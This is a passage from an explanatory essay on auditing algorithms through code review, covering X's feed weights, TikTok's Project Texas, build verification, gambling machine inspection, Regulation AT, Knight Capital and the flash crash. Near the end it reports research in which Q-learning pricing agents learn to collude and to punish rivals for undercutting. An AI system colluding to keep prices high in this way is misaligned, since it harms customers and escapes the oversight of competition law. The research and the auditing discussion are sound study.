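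The accounts people followed mostly reflected their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, an account of the research by the team, reports that the algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about looking after people or protecting nature. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans.

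The team traced this to replies. Only 6.8% of the participants' interactions were replies, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm appeared to learn more from a reply than from a like.

This is the finding that a reader of the 2023 weights had the best chance of predicting. Suppose the other 93.2% of interactions were all likes, and the model predicted replies and likes accurately. For every 100 interactions, replies would add 6.8 × 13.5 = 91.8 to the scores and likes would add 93.2 × 0.5 = 46.6, so replies would supply about two-thirds of the total. Nobody outside X knows whether the weights were still the same in late 2024. Even if they were, the reader would have needed to know which posts people reply to. If people mostly replied to friends they agreed with, the same weight would have filled their feeds with agreeable posts.

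The study observed feeds without changing any weights, so it couldn't prove on its own that replies caused the mismatch. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supplied some of the missing evidence when the study appeared in August 2026. He confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies and said that the reply predictor was the largest contributor to ragebait. He added that a month earlier X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an "order of magnitude". Outsiders can't easily check that figure because the earlier feed no longer exists.

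### Rebuilding the ranking stage

Outside researchers can't change X's code and observe the effect on real feeds. Li and Gao could change the code in their simulation because its ranking stage was their own copy of X's 2023 ranking stage. They used 40 million tweets from May to November 2024, only about 2.2% of which linked to websites on their lists of more and less credible sources.

Twitter did not release its ranking model, so the researchers trained their own with the same type of neural network. Their model uses 18 facts about a tweet, its author and the time of day, while Twitter's used several thousand. It predicts replies, retweets, likes and quotations, and the researchers combined these four predictions using the published weights. Quotations had no published weight, so the researchers chose 2.

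To convert the copy's scores into audience sizes, Li and Gao assumed that exposure rises in proportion to score, so a tweet with twice the median score reaches twice as many people. They also simulated how those people react, tuning the simulation until the number of replies per tweet resembled the real data. They then changed only the scoring rule. As a check, they compared the simulated audiences with the view counts that X displays. Among labelled tweets, less credible sources got 22.1% of the exposure in the simulation and 20.6% on X.

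Researchers tried 2,083 combinations of weights, and 74.3% of them shifted exposure towards the less credible sources. Even setting likes and retweets to zero, so that only replies and quotations counted, achieved just 6.9% of the improvement from a different formula. The weights that X published in August 2026 made no significant difference.

The formula that worked best multiplies the usual weighted sum by a number between 0 and 1:

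score = sum × 1 / (1 + exp(−(R − θ) / s))

R is the part of the sum that comes from replies and quotations, θ is a threshold, and s controls how gradually the multiplier changes around it. Suppose θ is 2 and s is 0.5. One tweet has a sum of 2.40, of which 1.35 comes from replies, and another has a sum of 2.31, of which 2.16 comes from replies. The usual formula ranks the first tweet higher. The new one multiplies the first sum by 0.21 and the second by 0.58, giving scores of about 0.51 and 1.34, so the second tweet ranks higher. With a threshold of 2, the less credible sources' share of exposure fell by about 8%.

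In the simulation, the average less credible tweet got only about 37% as much exposure as the average credible one (the real figure was 33%), although the paper's title implies that misinformation spreads faster. The new formula therefore increased an advantage that credible sources already had. It also did not single out false claims. When Li and Gao had a language model rate 400 tweets, the formula demoted the ones rated misleading slightly less than the others. The result was the same for tweets carrying X's crowd-written corrections.

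Epstein and colleagues' findings also weaken the assumption that replies are signs of thought. A feed that amplified posts only after they received replies could reduce the reach of unreliable websites but still show people more posts that anger them.

Much of the reconstruction depends on guesses about parts that X had not published. It assumes that the 2023 formula and weights were still in use in 2024, and it leaves out most of the steps that choose candidate posts and filter the results. It also keeps the model fixed, whereas a real one would learn from the feeds that the new formula produced. Li and Gao repeated the analysis with other model designs, training data and definitions of a thoughtful reaction. The main result held in all 46 variations, but all of them assumed that exposure rises in proportion to score. The study therefore identifies which component made the difference in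 the reconstruction, and its result is a good reason to run the same test on X itself.

### The limits of watching the feed

*Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) describes an internal audit in which Twitter found that its feed amplified the political right more than the left. Twitter had access that outside researchers lack, but its audit could not establish the cause because it counted how often people saw posts, which also depends on how users behave.

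Averages can also hide unequal treatment. Morosini and colleagues changed the apparent age, gender or location of some accounts but kept their behaviour the same. No effect averaged across all the personas remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Yet 26 of the 252 comparisons for individual personas were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and some of these effects were in opposite directions. An auditor who tested only the average would probably have reported that X ignored these traits.

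Artificial accounts make such controlled changes possible, but they differ from typical users. These accounts were all new, and X may treat new accounts differently from established ones. Their instructions encouraged them to react to at least one post in every five. They also never wrote replies, so X had no arguments of theirs to learn from, although replies were the reaction that seemed to matter most for real users. Studies with human participants have different problems. Participants in the February 2023 study were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and Gauthier and colleagues mostly had to rely on participants' own reports that they had stayed on their assigned feed.

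X can also change its algorithm in the middle of a study without telling anyone, and it controls much of the data. Milli and colleagues got their chronological feeds through Twitter's programming interface in February 2023, before its price rose steeply. Bekavac and Mayer note that the European Commission fined X in 2025 partly for failing to give researchers proper access to data. Morosini's team had to disguise its accounts with human-like delays and matching internet addresses, and X still locked some of them temporarily.

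Researchers can avoid these obstacles by experimenting on a more open platform. Northwestern University (2026) describes a study of 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write their own feeds. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three algorithms for eight weeks, and those whose feed rewarded engagement saw more contentious content than those given the other two. Because the researchers had written all three algorithms, they knew exactly how the feeds differed, but their results don't directly describe X's algorithm.

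Imana and colleagues propose a way to test a platform's model without seeing its code or learned parameters. An auditor would submit a trial post and a list of users whose race, sex or other relevant trait the auditor knows. The platform would return the model's relevance scores for those users, with random noise added to protect their privacy. In the team's example, an audit for bias in job advertisements needed roughly four times as many users because of the noise. Such an audit would measure the model's scoring separately from what users do afterwards, which none of the experiments on X could do. It would still miss any filter or multiplier applied after the model, and an auditor would have to look for those in the code.

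## TikTok: code review at the scale of a whole platform

TikTok once offered to let an outside company inspect all of its code for the hidden filters and multipliers that tests of a feed's model would miss. The short-video app has about 170 million monthly users in the United States, and its parent company, ByteDance, has large operations in China. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) warned in a court brief that the Chinese government might obtain Americans' personal data through ByteDance or get the company to secretly alter the feed, for example to spread disinformation or deepen social divisions.

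### Project Texas

TikTok's response became known as Project Texas. The company negotiated it in 2021 and 2022 with the committee of US agencies that reviews foreign investments, and submitted its last draft in August 2022. The federal appeals court ruling *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (D.C. Circuit, 2024) summarises the terms. A separate American subsidiary would run the US service. Oracle, an American software company, would store the data and inspect the source code. The government could order a shutdown in some circumstances.

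ByteDance's engineers would keep writing the code. They would send each update to a centre run by Oracle, which would keep it out of the American service until someone had reviewed it. Oracle would then compile the app itself and send it to the app stores, according to TikTok. A second outside firm would check that Oracle and the subsidiary had reviewed the code properly.

Oracle would have had more access than any inspector in the earlier cases, because it would have held the code, the data and the machines that ran the service. People who read X's published code in 2025 could not even build the program.

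In March 2023 US officials told TikTok that the plan was not enough. TikTok carried out parts of it anyway, and in May Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Will ‘Soon’ Grant Oracle Full Access to Code, Algorithm* (2023) reported that Oracle would soon have full access to the code and algorithm, including the material used for content moderation. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would bar the app from the United States unless ByteDance sold the American business. TikTok sued, and both sides had to explain in public what they thought a code review could do.

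### Two billion lines

The U.S. government (2024) relied on a sworn declaration by David Newman, a senior Justice Department official. Newman said ByteDance had put its source code at 2 billion lines in 2022, compared with about 50 million for Windows and 10 million for Zoom. Oracle had estimated that a review would take three years even if the code never changed during that time. Tech Policy Press' *Eight Notable Themes from US Court of Appeals Oral Arguments* quotes the government's lawyer, Daniel Tenny, who said the code changed 1,000 times a day. He called it "farcical" to suggest that reviewers would notice a change that favoured a Chinese narrative.

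Christopher Simkins, a security consultant who had represented the Justice Department on the same committee, replied for TikTok. He said the comparison with Windows was misleading because the 2 billion lines included everything on TikTok's servers. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines, less than 1% of the total. Google had reportedly reached 2 billion lines almost a decade earlier.

The plan gave Oracle 180 days for the first review. Software would scan the code and compare any open-source components with the public originals, and people would read selected parts. TikTok would supply a list of all the code's modules to guide the reviewers. They would also run the compiled program in a secure environment to see how it behaved. After the first review, they would only have to compare each update with the version they had already reviewed.

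A three-year review would cover about 1.8 million lines a day, and a 180-day review about 11 million. At the ten lines an hour that TrueAllele's co-founder assumed for his own program, one person would need roughly 100,000 years. Both estimates therefore depend on software doing nearly all the reading. Software could be good enough to find known kinds of malicious code, or a connection to a server that TikTok had not declared. Most of the 2 billion lines also probably have little to do with ranking, which helps. Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from X's finished feed for this reason, though X's published code was only about one three-thousandth the size of TikTok's.

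The code's rate of change is a better objection than its size. At 1,000 changes a day, ByteDance would make 180,000 changes before Oracle finished its first review. Most are presumably small, and a comparison tool can show exactly which lines differ, but a new one would arrive every 86 seconds on average. Delaying changes for review would also delay repairs. In a letter to Oracle, US Senator Markey (2026) later asked what would happen if China hid malicious code in an urgent security patch. Reviewers would be under the most pressure to approve such a patch quickly.

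### What the reviewers would look for

The two sides' arguments overstate their disagreement about what the code could reveal. Simkins wrote that the purpose of reviewing the recommendation code was to stop anyone from secretly manipulating the system once Oracle and the subsidiary had installed it. It was "not necessarily to inspect how the recommendation algorithm makes decisions", since those decisions depend largely on the videos and on users' behaviour. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Tenny uses this passage against TikTok and says that the reviewers would basically be looking for viruses or malware.

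So TikTok's own expert did not claim that Oracle could certify the feed as politically neutral by reading the code. TikTok relied on other controls for that. The subsidiary would train the recommendation models in the United States, on Oracle machines that ByteDance could not access, and Oracle would help audit which videos the company promoted.

TikTok's staff can promote a video by hand, a practice called "heating", and viewers can't tell when this has happened. Newman argued that China could use heating to push videos of its choice even if Oracle had verified every line of source code. This is correct, because reviewers can learn from the code that a promotion tool exists, but not how employees will use it. People who read the code for X's visibility filters had the same problem.

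Simkins answered that heating would leave records. Each promotion campaign has an identifying number, the American subsidiary would have to approve it before its videos reached American users, and Oracle would compare the records with TikTok's written policies. A complete log of promoted videos is much better evidence of favouritism than the source code. But this safeguard depends on the people who approve the campaigns, and the government predicted that the subsidiary's staff would give in to pressure from ByteDance.

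Newman also doubted that anyone could detect manipulation by watching the feed. In his example, a foreign adversary invades an American ally, and videos criticising America's relationship with that ally begin to spread. The feed would look much the same whether the videos were popular with Americans, TikTok's curators considered them newsworthy, or China had ordered their promotion.

This seems too pessimistic about large changes. Researchers could compare what people upload with what the feed shows, or run artificial accounts, as Morosini and colleagues did on X. They might well show that the feed had shifted, but to find out who had ordered the change, investigators would need the promotion records, messages between employees, or a witness.

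The dispute over personal data was similar. Newman said that Oracle could see data leave for China but could not tell whether ByteDance wanted it for ordinary engineering or for espionage. Simkins replied that the agreement allowed only narrow exceptions, and that access controls and traffic logs would protect the data at least as well as code review.

### What the courts decided

The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024. The court noted that the government had admitted having no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The government did say that ByteDance had censored content outside China at China's request, and the judges found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content on China's orders.

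The court did not decide whether code review works. It said the government did not dispute TikTok's account of the review methods or the 180-day deadline, only whether the review would be good enough. The judges called that last question "a matter of judgment, not of fact" and deferred to the government because national security was at stake. They might have treated code inspection differently in a case about a credit-scoring program, for example.

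Bomboy (2025) reports in *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect* that the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law the following month. It did so because of the risk to personal data. Free Press, an advocacy group that had opposed the law, complains in *The U.S. Supreme Court Dismisses Legitimate Free-Speech Concerns* that the Court let this concern alone justify restricting a platform used by 170 million people. The ruling is therefore even less informative than the lower court's about whether an inspector could find manipulation in the code.

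### The American joint venture

President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement of the law. In January 2026 a new joint venture, TikTok USDS, took over the American business and licensed the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance. According to Markey, the venture's own employees will review the source code and retrain the algorithm on American users' data. Oracle stores that data and will "assist" with the code review.

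On paper, this is weaker than the 2022 plan, which required Oracle to inspect all the code and another firm to check the work. After Oracle refused repeated requests to brief his staff, Senator Markey sent it a letter on 29 May 2026 asking whether its employees would review any code themselves, whether anyone had finished reviewing the code that ByteDance originally licensed, and which models the venture would retrain. Four months after the deal closed, even a senator could not find out what Oracle reviewed. Critics had predicted this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025).

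Retraining could help if ByteDance had trained a political preference into the model. Code review can't solve that problem because the preference would be in the learned parameters, which a model trained from scratch on other data would not inherit. If the venture instead continued training the existing model, some of the old preference might survive. Retraining would also leave any rule in the surrounding code unchanged, and whoever selected the new training data could introduce a new bias.

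### Matching the program to the code

Even a perfect code review doesn't help if the company runs a different program from the one reviewed. Build verification addresses this problem using file fingerprints. A standard function called SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, which serves as its fingerprint. The fingerprint of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but capitalising the first letter changes that to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint, so if an inspector's copy of a program has the same fingerprint as the installed one, they are the same program.

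A fingerprint of the source code won't match a fingerprint of the compiled program, because they are different files. Somebody has to compile the inspected source code and compare the result with the program in use. But ordinary compilers may insert the build time or a folder name, and either one changes the fingerprint completely. Engineers who want a reproducible build remove these differences and publish the exact versions of the tools they used. Anyone can then compile the same source code and should get an identical file. If several independent people do, the owner can't have added code during compilation without changing the fingerprint.

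One loophole is the compiler. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to a program whose source code is clean. People who all used that compiler would get matching fingerprints even though every copy of the program contained the back door.

Project Texas took a more direct route, in which Oracle would both inspect and compile the code. Oracle would then not have to trust ByteDance's copy of the program, although outsiders would have to trust Oracle. X's users are in a worse position because they can't take a fingerprint of a program on X's servers. The outside check that Musk promised would therefore need somebody with access to those servers.

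None of this covers values that a program fetches while running. In the toy feed from the first section, raising the reply weight from 1 to 10 put post B above post A. If the program gets that weight from a server each morning, the company can reverse the order of the two posts without changing the program, so its fingerprint will still match.

A retrained model causes a similar problem. The program may load whichever model file is newest, so its fingerprint stays the same even when the model changes. An inspector can fingerprint the model file too, but a match shows only that the file is unchanged, not what the model does. If the company retrains the model every day, the fingerprint will legitimately change every day. To check that a new file came from the approved training process, an inspector would have to repeat the training with the same data, the same random choices and often the same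 kind of hardware. Inspectors can instead record each setting and model as it goes live and keep copies for testing, but then they are auditing the operation of the service as well as its code.

### How gambling regulators check machines

Build verification works well for slot machines. In Nevada, manufacturers submit their games for approval, and the state has the programs tested before casinos may use them. Inspectors can later compare the fingerprint of a program installed in a casino with that of the approved version.

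They also have a specific property to check. Nevada requires that a machine theoretically pay back at least 75% of the money players bet. Suppose a machine takes one coin per play and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 500 coins and a 1 in 10 chance of paying 3. Its average payout is 500 × 0.001 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.8 coins, or 80%, so it passes. An inspector who has the code can calculate this exactly and look for a hidden condition that changes the odds. Someone who only played the machine might need many thousands of games to estimate the payout reliably, because so much of it comes from a rare prize.

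The system still depends on honest inspectors, because a fingerprint can't help if the person who approves the program is dishonest. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer who worked for Nevada's gambling regulator, used his access to rig slot machines so that they paid out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence.

A regulator could borrow several of these practices for TikTok, including surprise checks of the installed program and a ban on unapproved changes. But a slot machine has a small program that can go unchanged for years, and TikTok's recommendations, unlike a slot machine's odds, depend on what a billion other people have recently watched. There is also no equivalent of the 75% rule to set what share of a feed may be about a topic such as Taiwan or sadness.

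### Whether AI removes the problem of size

AI has made the argument about 2 billion lines much weaker than it was in 2024. If a line of code averages ten tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), TikTok's code contains about 20 billion. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, having a model read all of it once would cost $100,000, a trivial sum for a company of Oracle's size. A model could also read each of the 1,000 daily changes as they arrived.

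Reading every line is not enough, because a harmful effect may depend on several distant parts of the code. And if a model wrongly flagged even one line in 100,000, people would have 20,000 harmless lines to investigate. It therefore helps to give the model a narrow task and check its findings, as Bekavac and Mayer did.

Proofs can reduce the need to trust either the AI or the human reader. A language model can write a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and a separate program can check each step, so it doesn't matter whether the model is trustworthy. Such proofs were rarely practical without a language model's help, since engineers needed about 20 person-years to verify the seL4 operating system kernel.

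A proof establishes only the property that somebody specified. Suppose someone proves that a video decoder running in a single thread cannot crash with a memory error on any file up to a set size. This would be far stronger than a large number of tests, because it would cover every file within the limit. It would not cover larger files or multiple threads, and the decoder could still produce the wrong output without a memory error.

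Similar proofs could help with parts of a feed. An engineer might prove that the ranking code never reads an author's nationality, that it never promotes a video without an approved campaign number, or that it sends data only to addresses on a fixed list. Each proof would rule out one form of cheating, and a tool could recheck it after every update. A few hundred such proofs would have made the Oracle reviewers' job much easier.

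The claim that the feed does not manipulate people is different, because nobody has defined manipulation precisely enough to prove its absence. Suppose 8% of uploaded videos about Taiwan support China's position, but they make up 12% of the Taiwan videos that people see. Viewers may find those videos more entertaining, or somebody may have removed the most popular opposing videos from the training data. All three proofs above would hold in either case. A regulator could set a limit, such as no more than 10%, and test the feed against it, but the test could fail a feed that nobody had manipulated or pass one that somebody had. AI can take over much of the reading and proving, but people still have to decide which properties to require.

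### The Commission and the "rabbit hole effect"

The European Commission started instead from a suspected harm. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, describes a feedback loop in which the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the system treats repeated watching or liking as "positive signs of interest". A person who watches many videos about weight loss because they are struggling is therefore shown more of them.

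A simple model shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 5% of a user's videos are sad on the first day, the user is twice as likely to finish a sad video as any other, and each day's mix matches the mix of videos the user finished the day before. The share of sad videos rises to 9.5% on the second day, 17% on the third, 30% on the fourth and 63% by the sixth. Nothing in the rule refers to sadness, and it would increase the share of cookery videos in the same way for someone who liked cooking.

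TikTok's real feed is much more complicated, and its code might contain a safeguard. The D.C. Circuit's ruling mentions rules that "filter out and disperse certain content". An inspector could read those rules to see whether they apply to videos about sadness or dieting, which would be useful evidence about the company's precautions. But finding out whether the rules worked would require user data or an experiment.

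Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission's case concerns two duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok failed to properly assess how its recommender might create or worsen risks to users, and to take reasonable and effective measures against those risks. The Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone at TikTok wanted to harm users. A company can breach both duties even if its code works exactly as its engineers intended.

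The Commission's short notice describes the loop but does not give the evidence for it. The Commission did list its evidence for an earlier finding, from February 2026, that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay made TikTok addictive. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* reproduces that list, which includes TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to requests for information, as well as scientific research and interviews with experts. Source code is not on the list, though the internal documents may have described how the code works.

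TikTok rejects the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The findings are preliminary, but a final decision against the company could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's best defence would probably be data showing how often vulnerable users get long runs of such videos and how much its precautions reduce them.

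## Trading and pricing programs: harm that arises from interaction

On a financial exchange, programs belonging to rival firms react to one another, often within thousandths of a second, whereas the feedback loop that the European Commission describes at TikTok runs between one company's program and its users. No trading firm can see the others' code. In December 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises American futures exchanges, proposed requiring trading firms to keep their source code available for it to inspect.

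### Regulation AT and the subpoena dispute

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), known as Regulation AT, proposed safeguards against runaway orders and a duty to maintain a "source code repository". A firm would have had to keep a copy of every program it used in live trading, with a record of who had changed it, when and why. According to a summary by the law firm Katten, *Proposed CFTC Regulation To Impact Algorithmic Trading and Traders*, trading firms would have had to keep the code for five years and show it to CFTC or Justice Department staff on request, without a subpoena.

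Some firms feared they would have to store their code on government servers. The CFTC said it had never intended this, and rewrote the proposal in *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016). The new version would have covered about 120 firms and let staff see code only after the commissioners approved it. The commissioners could issue a subpoena, usually to investigate a suspected violation, or a "special call", for example to understand a market disruption when nobody suspected a crime.

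The revision also widened the list of records. Critics had argued that source code alone could not explain an odd trade, because market data or a changed parameter might have triggered it. The CFTC therefore added configuration files, parameters and the logs a trading system generates as it runs. The list then covered nearly all of a firm's deployed system, but not the other firms' systems it traded against.

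In his *Statement of Dissent* (2016), CFTC Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo pointed out that the agency could already get source code with a subpoena. A subpoena lets the owner challenge what the government demands and how it gets it, whereas the proposed special call would give the owner no say. Both required a Commission vote, so the special call would not be faster. Giancarlo also doubted that the CFTC could keep code safe. Hackers had recently taken 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency, and the CFTC's own servers had crashed in an attack a few days before the vote. He also warned that if the CFTC could demand trading code, other governments might demand code from Google or Apple.

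The campaign group Better Markets supported access to source code in its comments on the 2015 version of the proposal. It argued that without the code, regulators faced "the impossible task of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data alone". That is a good argument for access to code, but not for access without a subpoena. The duty to keep records was the more valuable part of the proposal, since a subpoena can't recover a version that a firm has deleted. The Managed Funds Association, an industry association, supported that duty and objected only to the "repository".

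Many firms also trade with software from outside suppliers, who don't let customers see the code. The revised proposal would still have made the trading firm responsible for handing over the code.

The CFTC withdrew the whole plan in 2020 by three votes to two. In its Federal Register notice (2020), the agency specifically rejected making firms hand over source code without a subpoena. It adopted a replacement that December by four votes to one, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Electronic Trading Rules* (2020). The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) put the duties on exchanges instead of trading firms. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must check all electronic orders before they can trade, and must tell the CFTC about any significant disruption.

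Commissioner Rostin Behnam objected that these principles were three sentences long and required nothing new of exchanges. Consumer groups added that the interests of exchanges and the public differ. Still, checking orders is the better way to stop a faulty program in time, because the check works whatever the fault is, though it does much less to explain the fault afterwards. The dispute over access has continued. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CFTC Proprietary Information Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that doesn't mention source code, would make the CFTC write rules on when it requests proprietary information and how it protects that information.

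### Knight Capital's missing update

Supporters of Regulation AT often cited Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million after a software error that lasted 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, reconstructed the events in its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

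Knight's order router took a customer's order, called a parent, and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

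In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied it to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Simplified, the servers now held two versions:

```
# Seven servers
if order.flag == "yes":
    retail_program(order)

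# The eighth server
if order.flag == "yes":
    power_peg(order)
```

On the morning of 1 August, orders began to arrive with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending child orders after a parent order had been filled. From 212 parent orders, it sent millions of child orders and traded 397 million shares, an average of almost 1.9 million shares per parent.

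From about 8:01, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This reactivated the old code on those servers, and they began to flood the market too.

Someone who read only the new code would have found nothing wrong, but a reader who also had the old code could have seen that both used the same flag, that the router could still call Power Peg, and that Power Peg's counter was no longer in the right place. Power Peg had been idle for nine years, but because it could still be called, it was more dangerous than the abandoned files in X's repository, which nothing in the published code calls.

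Even that reader would have needed to know what was on each server. Comparing the fingerprints of the eight installed programs would have shown within seconds which one differed, without anyone reading the code. The SEC similarly concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. It also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, a check that would have caught the error from outside the program, whatever the cause.

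The records that Regulation AT later proposed, especially the logs, would have helped investigators of such a failure but would not have stopped it. The rule applied to futures, so it would not have covered Knight's share trading. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. Nothing in the order suggests that anybody at Knight meant to disrupt the market.

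### Rules that are harmless on their own

Knight's loss came from two versions of one company's program. Emergent behaviour is harder to find when the programs belong to different owners, because each program may work exactly as its owner intended.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Staff of the CFTC and the SEC later described a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands, it would sell 900. But as prices fell, high-speed trading programs began passing contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves. If that raised the volume to 50,000, the program would sell 4,500, even though hardly anyone wanted to hold them.

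Someone reading the selling program's code could have noticed that it ignored prices and called that reckless. But the program's effect on the market depended on how other firms' programs reacted, which its code did not show.

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two new copies of a textbook about flies on Amazon, each priced at more than $1 million. He worked out from the daily changes that the first seller was setting its price at 0.9983 times the second's, while the second was setting its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each rule is reasonable on its own. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper. The second perhaps didn't own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if somebody ordered one. Together the rules multiplied the price by about 1.27 in every round, which takes a $50 book past $20 million in 55 rounds. The price peaked at $23.7 million before somebody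 stepped in.

Anyone could have predicted this with a calculator, but only if they had both rules. A regulator that held the code of many firms could therefore run their programs against each other. But the 120 firms that Regulation AT would have covered form 7,140 pairs, and in a real market the harm may appear only when dozens of programs run at once. The simulation would also need realistic prices, delays and customers.

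### How two programs learned to keep prices high

The textbook's sellers wrote their own pricing rules. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) instead studied programs that had to learn how to set prices. They put pairs of these programs in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, knew nothing about the market in advance, and were instructed only to earn profit.

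In each round, both firms choose a price at the same time. Each unit costs 1 to make. Customers prefer the cheaper product but don't all switch to it, and some buy nothing if both are expensive. In this market, ordinary competition leads to a price of about 1.47, and each firm earns about 0.22 per round. If the two acted as a single monopolist, they would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 each. Cartels normally break up because their members are tempted to undercut each other. Here, either firm could cut its price from 1.92 to 1.65 and earn 0.41 in the next round, while the other's profit fell to 0.20.

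The programs use a standard method called Q-learning. Each keeps a table that estimates how much profit every possible price will bring in the long run, given the prices both firms charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 combinations of previous prices and so 3,375 entries in the table. After each round, the program updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

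new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The experiment used a δ of 0.95, and an α of 0.15 in the case the researchers studied most closely.

Suppose the entries for a high price and a price cut both stand at 6.00. The program charges the high price, earns 0.34 and moves to a position whose best entry is 6.2. The new value for the high price is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 6.2), or 6.03. Another time, the program cuts its price and earns 0.41, but the rival then cuts too, and the best entry is now only 5.6. The value of the price cut falls to 5.96. The program has begun to favour the high price, although the price cut earned more immediately.

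At first the programs choose prices at random, so that they try everything. Over time they choose at random less often and more often pick the price with the highest value. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, each lasting until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

They measured the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

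An average profit of 0.32 would give a gain of (0.32 − 0.22) / (0.34 − 0.22), or about 0.83. Across all the settings for learning and experimentation, the gain was between 0.70 and 0.90. Prices were nearly always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's. Collusion was still substantial with three or four firms, though it weakened as the number of firms grew.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. The programs had learned to punish undercutting with a temporary price cut.

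Two further tests support this reading. Programs without a memory of past prices, which can't punish anybody, priced almost competitively. When the researchers lowered δ from 0.95 to 0.35, so that the programs cared much less about the future, the gain dropped from over 0.80 to 0.16. (Much of what remained may have come from rounding, because the competitive price was not among the 15 choices.)

The source code contains the updating formula, the list of prices and a goal of maximising profit, but no instruction to punish a rival. The punishment comes from the 3,375 learned numbers in each program's table, which depend on what the other program did during training. This model is small enough that an inspector could also use the table to look up how a program responds when its rival cuts its price. But to work out what customers would end up paying, the inspector would need both firms' tables.

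American competition law makes this worse because it generally prohibits agreements between competitors, not high prices that each firm reaches independently. Two companies that installed such programs in good faith might have made no agreement, so an investigator who searched their code and emails for one would find nothing.

### Whether real programs collude

The most obvious objection is that the programs learn slowly. At a typical setting, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. Calvano and colleagues note that prices began to rise much earlier. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, but a simulated rival may behave quite differently from the real one.

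In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined the inner workings of this kind of algorithm and saw no immediate reason for alarm. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices stayed high when programs learned only from the price they had charged, but fell to near the competitive level when programs also worked out what their other prices would have earned. This is encouraging for code inspection, because a reader can see which method a program uses. Finding the first method would be a warning sign, but it would not prove that customers paid more.

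The best evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing software around 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that stations with no local competitor did not increase their profit margins after adopting it. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it, as would be expected if the software weakened competition. However, the researchers had no access to the software and had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in how they set prices. They could show a probable harm, but not whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or followed a simpler rule.

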